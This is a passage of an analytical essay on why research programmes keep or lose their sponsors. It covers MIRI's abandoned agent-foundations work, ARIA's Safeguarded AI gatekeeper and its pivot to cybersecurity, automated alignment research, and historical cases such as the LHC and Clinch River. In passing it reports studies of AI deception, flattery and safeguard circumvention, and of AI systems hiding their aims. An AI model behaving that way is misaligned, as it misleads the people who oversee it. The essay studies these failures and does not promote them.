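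The Human Brain Project won its funding with a broad promise, and the trouble began when its managers acted as if only one interpretation of that promise counted. The project then kept its coalition by broadening its work again, which left less room for the simulation. Whether this diluted the project depends on whose aim one treats as the original. To a cognitive neuroscientist, the broadening in 2015 repaired a project that the managers had diluted in 2014 by narrowing it.

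AI safety shows both effects at once. Alignment researchers in Britain have gained a government sponsor, probably partly thanks to a word that also covered weapons and crime. They now depend on an institute whose closest partners mainly want protection from criminals and hostile states. If those partners' needs grow, alignment's share of the institute's budget can shrink without another change of name. The total budget would not show this, so the institute's annual spending on alignment is a more useful figure. In the United States, the wider remit has brought in little money.

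## When outside progress overtakes the plan: MIRI and Safeguarded AI

People outside a research programme can end it without taking any interest in it, as the makers of ordinary workstations did when their products overtook the Fifth Generation's special machines. Alignment agendas are especially exposed to this because they have to produce results before somebody builds the systems they are concerned with, and the companies building those systems set the pace.

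### Too late, or no longer needed

Researchers call their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive "timelines". Suppose a theory of safe AI needs ten years of work and its backers expect AGI in fifteen. Then several new models turn out much better than expected, and the backers shorten their timeline to five years. Nobody has found a mistake in the theory, but on the new timeline it would be finished five years after AGI arrives.

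Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a careful sponsor would think in probabilities. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year and the average wait is *T* years, the chance that a project lasting *n* years finishes before AGI arrives is e<sup>−*n*/*T*</sup>.

| Average wait for AGI | Ten-year agenda finishes first | Two-year project finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 51% | 88% |
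| 5 years | 14% | 67% |

With the longer wait, the slow agenda was as good a bet as the quick project if its success would be worth 1.7 times as much. The shorter wait raises that threshold to five times. Sponsors will therefore move towards quick projects even if they think as highly of the slow agenda as before. But a 14 per cent chance of success may still be worth funding if the quick projects can't solve the same problem.

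Outside progress can also make part of a programme unnecessary. If a team plans to spend four years training an AI system to write proofs, and commercial models will do this in two, the sponsor gets very little for its money. Only the team loses from this, because the faster progress helps the programme's goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up an agenda because it expected the results to come too late, whereas Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, cancelled work because it expected others to do it anyway.

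### MIRI and the problem of trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI, a non-profit long based in Berkeley, California, in 2000. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, nearly the opposite of MIRI's present aim, because they assumed it would also be more moral than people. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", its name for the mathematical theory of agents.

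One of the central problems is "tiling agents". *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes it as the question of when a self-modifying agent will preserve properties such as safety.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and may open a valve only after proving that the pressure will stay safe. It is designing a faster successor that will follow the same rule. It can't check the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the first system can't foresee. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor will open a valve only after proving that doing so is safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that every valve the successor opens will therefore be safe to open.

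The first system can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the successor reasons from the same axioms, the first system would have to prove that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion, which Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's results, rules out. If such a system can prove "if I can prove this valve is safe, then it is safe", it can already prove that the valve is safe. It can therefore trust the successor only about valves it could have approved itself, so it hardly needs a successor. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

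No company builds AI that acts only on proofs, so the example is artificial. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem at MIRI, thinks the more general difficulty is that an agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. People will be in the same position if they have to decide whether to trust a very capable AI system.

### How MIRI gave up two agendas

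In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second agenda, which involved much more engineering. The researchers looked for a way to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by the usual methods. They kept most of this work secret, partly because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped the project partly because it was moving slowly. Soares argued that alignment researchers were working "under a deadline", so it was better to give up on a sufficiently slow project and try something else.

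Unlike the Super Collider or Superalignment, MIRI's project ended because the people leading the research had lost hope in it. MIRI was not short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, its donors had been generous, and it decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter. Roughly two-thirds of the support it listed came from Open Philanthropy.

That makes it look more like a technical failure, but this is hard to judge because the research was secret. Demski later wrote that secret research is probably much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. It was also never clear to him what would happen if MIRI found something good. If he is right, secrecy may have caused some of the slowness that Soares gave as a reason for stopping.

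The agent foundations team continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 some of MIRI's staff were surprised by how capable OpenAI's GPT-4 was, and by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings about extinction. At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

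That June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

Shorter timelines can't be the whole explanation. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. On the simple model above, a ten-year agenda would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of finishing first. Soares and Yudkowsky must also have thought that the theory needed far longer than ten years or was unlikely to work. Both believed that people were not yet intelligent enough to attempt alignment and should first find ways to enhance their own minds.

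The decision also fits oddly with MIRI's new policy. If governments halted AI development, theorists doing slow work would have the time they needed, and people would want their results. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separately funded group but decided against it. Its leaders still thought the work was worth doing, but not promising enough for MIRI to support. Independence also had some advantages for the researchers, who could now ask for money from people who disagreed with MIRI's campaign.

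### Where the researchers went

Funding was hard to find at first. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future and then on grant and job applications. That August, after more than a month without a job, he asked readers for monthly payments on Patreon. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of subscribers at his highest tier to earn a salary. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but got relatively little, so most of them had to apply on their own.

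Two years later, several of them found an institution again. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, announces that Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. (Eisenstat may have left MIRI much later than the others, because a copy of its staff page on Longterm Wiki still lists him as a researcher in 2026.)

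Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution. Agent foundations is one of many areas it hopes to cover.

According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution has $108 million to start with and will get $52 million more if its hiring succeeds and it needs the computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was MIRI's largest supporter in 2020 and is Resolution's only funder so far. So the theorists changed organisations but depend on much the same sponsor, with far more money.

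Coefficient Giving funded this theoretical work in 2026, when most people in the field expected powerful AI sooner than they had in 2024. Shorter timelines therefore don't always drive sponsors away from theory. Resolution's founders argue that AI systems can now do some of the theoretical work. The outside progress that led MIRI's leaders to give up on the team also helped its members find a new sponsor.

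### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI is a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI* gives the total budget as £59 million.

David Dalrymple, the first programme director, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in places like power stations and hospitals without having to trust it. Suppose an AI system balances electricity supply and demand. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, for example that an action must not raise the chance of a blackout by more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The AI system proposes an action, along with a proof that the action meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" blocks any action without a valid proof. The operators must still trust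 the model, the specification and the program that checks the proofs, but these are much easier to examine than a neural network.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

| Original area | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | Train AI systems to use these tools | ARIA cancelled it before the main phase |
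| Applications | Try the approach on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA moved new projects to cybersecurity |

The machine-learning area was to get £18 million, almost a third of the total. ARIA would first pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then give the £18 million to one non-profit, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

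ARIA cancelled the second phase shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November, describes how this happened. Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the teams, because he expected general-purpose models to learn most of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

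Dalrymple's evidence was that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found the same pattern. This is better evidence than MIRI had for its decision, because outsiders can check METR's measurements, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky relied mainly on their own sense of how hard alignment is.

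His forecast also seems to have been right so far. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own. The test's designers estimated that this would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. Proving software safe is a different task from rebuilding it, but AI systems have also improved at mathematics. Resolution's founders point to AI's disproof in 2026 of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

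The applicants lost some time because of the cancellation, but most of the money was still available, and ARIA moved all £18 million to the tools. ARIA also explained its decision publicly, which DARPA did not do when it dropped the goal of machine intelligence.

### From the gatekeeper to the firewall

In early 2026 ARIA changed the applications as well. It let existing projects finish but cancelled the planned second phase and focused new work on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

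This second change affected the founding rationale more than the first. Dalrymple had hoped developers might keep the most dangerous AI behind gatekeepers instead of offering it to everyone as a chatbot. By 2026 they were making such models widely available, and ARIA says this falsified the programme's hypothesis. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI that is already in general use.

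The new projects should produce software that attackers can't easily break. Dalrymple's favourite example was a firewall with a machine-checked proof of its security, which could protect the internet connections of water systems and power grids. The new direction also suited the sponsor, ARIA, because its incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had run the DARPA programme that showed a decade earlier that verification could make software much more secure. Teams now work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build.

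ARIA says that its core mission is unchanged. The tools are the same, but their purpose has shifted. The original plan would have restricted what a powerful AI system could do, even if it had the wrong goals. A verified firewall may keep such a system out of a power grid, but it won't restrict the system anywhere else. Researchers who joined for the gatekeeper could fairly call this coalition drift, though ARIA announced the change openly and kept funding the work.

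The revised programme also depends more on other people's alignment research. It relies on many AI agents to write the proofs. The agents needn't be fully trustworthy, because a small program checks their work, but people still have to decide whether the specification matches what they meant. Ammann writes that the benefit will depend on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and lists this among the programme's open questions.

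### What AI can do for alignment research

OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to automate alignment research. Its co-leader Jan Leike later worked on an experiment of this kind at Anthropic.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem Superalignment had also studied (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They measured how much the agents closed the gap in performance between a strong model given simple training from the weak supervisor and one trained on correct answers. If the first gets 60 per cent of answers right and the second gets 80 per cent, a method that reaches 70 per cent has closed half the gap. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap on a set of chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22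 an hour.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested whether agents could reduce ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model on a single chip, and used the test results to improve the method. For all ten failures, the best methods improved the scores while largely preserving the model's other abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

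For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. A model that started at 60 per cent honest answers would therefore reach 94 per cent with the agents' methods and 68 per cent with the researchers'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

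The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. They could keep testing and revising, and the headline result is for the best of their methods. A person with a month and the same equipment would probably do better than one with eight hours. But sponsors will care about the cost of a result, and agents that can work cheaply day and night have a real advantage.

Models still seem to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. In their launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Resolution's founders write that people learn to choose the right theorems and experiments through long practice and close mentoring, and that models can't yet choose them as well as the best researchers. They add that when work depends on this judgement, some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch.

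This is the founders' opinion, and testing it would require many examples. Suppose experts had picked the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs. A model that guessed every time would agree with them on 40 to 60 pairs in about 19 tests out of 20, so a score of 60 would be weak evidence of good judgement.

### Whether this favours goals that are easy to score

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments from conceptual work, which means deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects agents to take over much of the experimental work fairly soon, but he counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though the people who design benchmarks now often run experiments too. This fits the evidence so far. Chen and colleagues' agents improved scores on benchmarks that people had designed, and Resolution's founders still rely on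 people to decide which research is worth doing.

The effect on timing could be large. Suppose AI agents speed up experiments tenfold and don't help with anything else. An agenda that needs eight years of experiments and two of conceptual work then takes 2.8 years instead of ten. One that needs two years of experiments and eight of conceptual work still takes 8.2. If AGI is five years away, only the first agenda now finishes in time, and a sponsor who looks only at speed will drop the second.

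There are two problems with concluding that sponsors should fund whatever agents can score. First, benchmarks can mislead, as the research on "safetywashing" showed, and agents that make thousands of attempts will find a benchmark's weaknesses faster than people do. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on other benchmarks for this reason. Second, as they also note, automation is relatively safe when an objective test decides whether a method works. It is more dangerous when the only check is a human judge who may miss errors, as with many of the hardest alignment problems.

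The other problem follows from Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning work, which was that he expected others to produce the same thing soon. If agents will soon do the easily scored alignment work for $22 an hour, a sponsor has less reason to assign scarce researchers to it and more reason to fund what agents can't yet do. Easily scored agendas may get most of the early results, but an extra human researcher could still achieve more on other work.

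Better experiments may also help with the harder questions. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test methods for scalable oversight and for detecting AI systems that hide their aims. If those methods improve, people could trust agents with more of the conceptual work later.

### The case for slow theory

A computer can check a proof completely, which it can't do for most experiments, so theory isn't always hard to score. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders argue that this makes theory well suited to automation. Researchers can reject a bad idea when either its proof or its experiment fails, so they can let agents try many more ideas at once. The founders admit that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

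Even if it does, the agents will need something to work on. In the earlier example, the theory needs ten years of work and AGI is five years away. If AI systems become useful research assistants after three years, and people keep working until then, seven years of work will remain. They can finish it in the last two years if AI makes them 3.5 times as fast. If the sponsor instead stops the work now and restarts it when the assistants arrive, AI must make them five times as fast. This calculation leaves out that the few people who understood the problem may have taken other jobs by then.

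Timelines could also be wrong. *Why I funded PIBBSS* describes a $25,000 grant to an organisation that supports basic research in AI safety, made partly because such work might prove critical if AGI takes longer than the funder expects. Governments might slow AI down, as MIRI hopes. In either case, theoretical research would have more time, and sponsors who had closed every slow agenda would regret it.

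Some researchers also doubt that testing can ever be enough. RESI, the new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, points out that tests can find failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field turned vague ideas about secrecy into precise definitions and then into methods in everyday use. That precedent is encouraging, but it may be harder to repeat in AI theory because good intentions are harder to define than secrecy.

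The usual funding system probably provides too little of this work. *AFFINE*, a retrospective on a programme for new researchers, argues that money and status go to results that are easy to recognise. Most training programmes last a few months, so newcomers choose problems they can finish in that time. MIRI's former researchers had trouble finding money in 2024. This is some evidence that the system underfunds such work, though funders may have shared Soares and Yudkowsky's doubts about the research.

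Those doubts are the main counterargument. MIRI worked on agent foundations for eleven years, and the two people who had sponsored the work did not think it would succeed in time. Even Gillen concedes that the new team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers slowing AI development a higher priority. He is unsure how much AI will speed up the team's research, and before joining he worried that work on automation could also make AI advance faster.

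It seems reasonable to keep some slow theory going. A handful of theorists cost very little compared with the rest of the field, and short timelines make their success less likely but not impossible. It is much less clear that a whole organisation should rely on AI to make theory fast enough. The last $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, and neither will show whether the theory is getting faster. A better test would be to choose a few problems that were already open when MIRI let its team go, such as a specific question about tiling agents, and see how many the new team can solve with AI's help by an agreed date.

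## What programmes that survived did differently, and how alignment differs from both

Most of the programmes that lost their support had rising costs, late milestones, angry colleagues and nervous sponsors. These are useful warning signs only if they are rarer in programmes that lasted. The Large Hadron Collider, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project all reached their goals, though each had enough trouble for a pessimist to have predicted its end.

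### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's governing council gave final approval to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1996, three years after Congress stopped the Super Collider, at an estimated cost of 2.8 billion Swiss francs. By 2009 the cost had passed 4.3 billion francs, according to Riordan. With labour and partners' contributions in kind, the total came to nearly $10 billion, not far below the last estimates for the Super Collider, though inflation had made the dollar worth less by then.

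The worst moment came in September 2001, when CERN's managers revealed that costs had risen 850 million francs above the 2.6 billion available. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the causes. Magnets accounted for 330 million, including 150 million for unplanned prototypes. Outside contractors added 150 million, computing 120 million, and trouble digging a cavern for one of the detectors 70 million. Countries outside CERN had also paid 50 million less than expected.

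Luciano Maiani, the director general, said only 480 million of this was for items in the collider's original budget, an overrun of about 18 per cent. CERN had expected its general budget to absorb the rest. The US Energy Department had made the Super Collider look cheaper in much the same way, by leaving out costs it expected others to pay.

CERN's managers blamed the 1996 deal, in which the council approved the collider but cut 900 million francs from the budget and left nothing for contingencies. Council members held the managers responsible. Hermann Schunck of Germany's research ministry said they had not taken the tight budget seriously, and Ian Halliday, the British delegate, asked why nobody had warned the council earlier. Members of Congress had asked the Energy Department similar questions about the SSC. But Schunck also said, "We are not in an SSC situation", and said he expected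 everyone to avoid endangering the collider.

The council appointed outside reviewers under Robert Aymar, the head of an international fusion project. They blamed the managers, praised the staff and found the design sound, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). CERN agreed to check its spending against progress much more often and to count staff salaries as a project cost for the first time. It paid for the overrun by stretching payments to 2010 and cutting other research, while the starting date slipped to 2007. It planned to run its older accelerators less and then switch them off for at least a year. The theorist Alvaro De Rújula thought that cutting research so deeply "may be suicidal". So the LHC survived partly at the expense of other science, which critics of the Super Collider had feared would happen in America.

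Riordan gives several reasons why CERN could do this. Its council represents the ministries that pay for the laboratory and usually decides by consensus, so the collider never faced a yearly vote on its existence. Those ministries also pay for other sciences, whose objections the council had to consider before it approved the machine. CERN already had an experienced staff and a 27-kilometre tunnel. It also secured money or equipment from Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States before the council approved the collider, bringing the total to more than 20 nations, whereas the Super Collider's managers started building before they looked for partners. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb add that without the foreign contributions CERN might have had to build the LHC in two stages, starting with a less powerful machine.

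One case cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. An existing site was not enough to save ISABELLE, which lost its sponsor despite having an experienced laboratory around it. Freedom from yearly votes probably helped the LHC a great deal. If it had needed fresh approval every year from 1996 to 2009, with a 95 per cent chance each time, it would have had only about an even chance of lasting. Although the council was not an easy sponsor, its members argued over how to pay for the machine and not, as Congress did, over whether to have one.

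### The space station's one-vote escape

The space station had no such protection. President Reagan announced it in 1984 with a development cost of $8 billion. By 1993 NASA's estimate had passed $35 billion, though it now included assembly in orbit. President Clinton ordered NASA to cut the next five years' costs from $14.4 billion to $9 billion. Even the cheapest new design would have cost more than that, but he went ahead with a smaller station.

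On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to end the space station by 216 votes to 215. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993), 104 Democrats and 112 Republicans voted to keep the station, while 153 Democrats, 61 Republicans and one independent voted to end it. A defeat would not necessarily have killed the station, since the bill set spending limits and the Senate could still have revived it, as it had revived the Super Collider in 1992. Five days later the House voted on the station's funding and kept it by 220 to 196, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

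Between those two votes, the same House voted to end the Super Collider. The table compares the two projects, with votes in favour first. The September 1993 count for the station is from the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*.

| Vote | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1992 | 237–181 | 181–232 |
| Senate, 1992 | 63–34 | 62–32 |
| House, June 1993 | 216–215, then 220–196 | 150–280 |
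| Senate, September 1993 | 59–40 | 57–42 |
| House, June 1994 | 278–155 | Already cancelled |

The Senate treated the two projects almost identically, so the collider's fate depended on the House. In June 1993 the station had at least 66 more supporters there than the collider did. Jobs explain some of the difference. The delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas, which had much of the work, backed the station almost unanimously, and one opponent called it "the biggest pork barrel ever sent into space". But 18 of California's 52 members voted to cancel the station, although more than 4,000 people in the state worked on it. The White House also lobbied harder for the station than for the collider. Vice-President Al Gore went to the Capitol to plead for it, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 telephone calls in 36 hours.

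Canada, Japan and several European countries had been partners in the station since 1988, and the administration now added Russia. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) credits the much larger majority in 1994 to the redesign, the cost-cutting and the agreement with Russia. The agreement came too late to explain the station's narrow survival in June 1993, but it probably helped protect the station afterwards. It also changed the founding rationale. In 1993 supporters had told the House that the station would keep America ahead of other nations in space, but a year later they were defending a joint project with its old rival. This coalition drift strengthened the programme. The station gave the White House a project to pursue with Russia, whereas Japan's possible contribution to the Super Collider had competed with aid to Russia for the White House's attention.

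### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA. Its American sponsors expected to spend $200 million a year for fifteen years, and Congress renewed the funding each year. Elke Jordan, who set up the project's office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls the annual budget process "a nail-biter" in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*.

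Many biologists were as hostile to the project as other physicists were to the Super Collider, because they too feared that it would take money from individual researchers' grants. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah organised a campaign in which 55 people from 33 institutions wrote to NIH's acting director, according to the NHGRI, the institute that grew out of Jordan's office. Some doubted that the work was feasible. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology, David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, first estimated that it would take 100 years.

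People in Washington often compared the genome project with the Super Collider. Jordan replied that the genome project could produce useful results without first building an expensive machine. The researchers began with maps. A genetic map shows the order of known markers along the chromosomes, which helps other scientists find the gene behind an inherited disease. A physical map provides landmarks for putting pieces of sequence in the right place. Both maps would have been useful even if Congress had then stopped the project. The targets below are from the US Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

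| Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map with 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
| Finished sequence at under $0.25 a letter | Under $0.09 | November 2002 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 99%, at the same accuracy | April 2003 |

The list makes the project look smoother than it was. The genetic map at first fell several years behind schedule, according to Anderson's *Creation Of Linkage Map Falters, Posing Delay For Genome Project*. Reviewers had rejected some proposals for the work as "boring", and some funded scientists drifted to more interesting problems. Yet overall progress towards the goals of the first five-year plan was so fast that the agencies replaced the plan in 1993, two years early, according to NHGRI's *1993*. DARPA, by contrast, had quietly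 moved away from machine intelligence because its work was going worse than planned.

The last row also shows that a programme can have a countable finish without covering everything. The sponsors promised to sequence most of the part of the genome that contains genes, not every letter. Because they had said so in advance, nobody had to argue in 2003 about whether the project was over.

Jordan also describes how the critics became users. Laboratories released their data quickly, under rules that the main sequencing groups agreed in Bermuda in 1996. Once biologists could use the sequences of yeast and other organisms, they began lobbying for their own favourite species to be sequenced next. James Watson, the project's first director at NIH, set aside 5 per cent of the budget, by Jordan's account, for research on its ethical and social effects. Critics then began applying for grants instead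 of writing letters of complaint. The money did pay for research on the dangers they had raised, though it could also be seen as a way of buying them off, and Jordan is not a neutral source.

NIH shared the work with the Energy Department, which had started first, and with the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the trust raised its share of the sequencing from a sixth to a third and brought its total commitment to £205 million, as the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) reported. The project also survived the loss of its leader. Watson resigned in 1992 after a quarrel with NIH's director over gene patents, and an acting director ran the office until Francis Collins took over.

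Then a private company, Celera, began sequencing the genome by a faster and more disputed method. Commercial competition had made the Fifth Generation's special computers pointless, and it could have given Congress a reason to stop funding the public genome project. But *Notes from a Revolution* credits the rivalry with an earlier and better result than either side would have produced alone. The public project offered data that anyone could use for free, which Celera's success would not automatically replace.

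### Clinch River and the opposite error

A coalition can also hold together for too long. The Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee was meant to make more nuclear fuel than it used by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to run short of affordable uranium and to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, when it actually had 103. President Nixon backed the project in 1971, and electricity companies promised $257 million of the projected $400 million cost (Sokolski, 2019, *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*).

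The economist Linda Cohen said that three assumptions had justified the Clinch River breeder reactor: fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming market for ordinary reactors. By 1975, she said, all three had clearly failed (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate Professor of Economics, UC Irvine*). That year the House voted 227 to 136 against deleting money for the reactor's construction (LCV, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, 1975), and the government kept trying to build it for eight more years.

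Cohen and Noll (1983), in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*, explain why this happens. Once a programme has begun, politicians have reasons to hurry through the research and start building a demonstration plant, to continue after the expected benefits no longer justify the cost, and to play down the original commercial goal. Clinch River's managers had given subcontracts to companies all over the country, so members of Congress from many states had constituents who would lose jobs if it closed. As its costs grew, the government cut back the smaller research projects that might have led to a better breeder. In Cohen's view, researchers learn that small projects don't last, so they look for one "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

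By 1982 the cost estimate for Clinch River had reached $3.6 billion, about five times the $699 million that Congress had authorised. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that the estimate left out the plutonium for fuel, and that the forecast of $8 billion in net revenue could be as much as $3.6 billion too high. GAO also said that such figures should not dominate a decision about a research project, which is fair, since a demonstration plant may lose money and still teach engineers something. But this argument did little to help Clinch River, because the plant was meant to prepare for an industry that was no longer expected soon.

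The Senate voted 49 to 48 to keep the Clinch River reactor in 1982, according to LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982), and 56 to 40 to end it in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the government had spent $1.6 billion and needed another $1.5 billion to finish. Henry Sokolski, who campaigned against the reactor, says he won over the conservative Heritage Foundation without first making an economic argument. He asked its research director why it was supporting an enormous public works project in the home state of Howard Baker, a senator the foundation disliked. The foundation changed sides, which made it easier for conservatives to vote with environmentalists. Sokolski may exaggerate his own part, and he also mentions a film of safety tests in which concrete exploded on contact with the reactor's coolant. Still, his story suggests that bad programmes,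 like good ones, can lose their coalitions for accidental reasons.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six American programmes, including Clinch River, the space shuttle and communications satellites. Cohen told Michaud that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though research on solar cells had succeeded technically. In her view, the other four failed because nobody changed them after learning that they probably wouldn't work, not because they lost money.

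In the two programmes that did well, the government had tried several competing designs at once. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (Noll, 2003) says the government cancelled both too early, when the new technologies began to create losers among the companies involved. So the political incentives that kept a bad project alive also led the government to cancel two good ones.

Survival is therefore a poor measure of success. The LHC found the Higgs boson, and biologists everywhere use the genome, but the space station's success is more doubtful. While it was being designed, Cohen complained that the money was going into the platform, with little for experiments, and that its main attraction was contracts. If he was right, the station could be grouped with Clinch River as a programme that lasted because too many people would have lost out if it ended.

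### Which signs separate the survivors

The next table sets the three survivors beside the two cancelled programmes. "Yes" means that the warning sign was present.

| Warning sign | LHC | Space station | Human genome | Super Collider | Clinch River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost far above the early estimate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed dates | Yes | Yes | Yes, early on | Yes | Yes |
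| Critics say it starves other research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly votes on its money | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founding rationale weakens or changes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Few useful results before the end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Few committed partners outside one government | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, by the end |
| No concession that satisfies critics | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

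Missed dates and complaints from other scientists appear in every column, so on their own they hardly help predict which programme will end. High costs and yearly votes are nearly as common. A changed rationale is harder to interpret. It hurt the Super Collider, but the station's new rationale brought in a new partner.

Only the last two signs clearly separate the programmes that survived from those that failed. Clinch River started with a partner, but by 1982 the electricity companies' $257 million was about 7 per cent of the estimated cost, and taxpayers were paying the rest. The Super Collider's physicists refused to make it smaller. The survivors made concessions. CERN cut its other research, NASA accepted a smaller station, and the genome project shared its data and paid for work on its own dangers.

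This pattern is easy to overstate. If a feature unrelated to survival is present in two of five programmes, there is a one in ten chance that those are exactly the two that were cancelled. Anyone who tries eight such features has a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Knowing that the critics later gave up also makes it easier to call a concession satisfactory. The order of events is better evidence. The station's majority grew after the redesign and the agreement with Russia, and opposition to the genome project faded after biologists began to use its data.

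A larger sample supports the doubts about cost. McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015), in *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, examined 278 major American weapons programmes that entered full development between 1970 and 2007, of which the government cancelled 53. They could measure cost growth for 176 of the programmes. The government cancelled 20 per cent of those whose costs rose by at least half, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. High cost growth is therefore a warning sign, but a weak one, since four out of five programmes that had it survived.

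The state of the whole defence budget mattered much more. The government cancelled 33 programmes in 12 years of sharply falling budgets (about 2.8 a year) and 20 in the other 31 years (about 0.6 a year). Weapons programmes differ from colliders, partly because they have a customer waiting, but the pattern fits 1993, when fear of the deficit nearly ended the space station and helped to end the Super Collider. Researchers who watch only their own milestones will miss the risk from the wider budget.

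### Small teams with little to close

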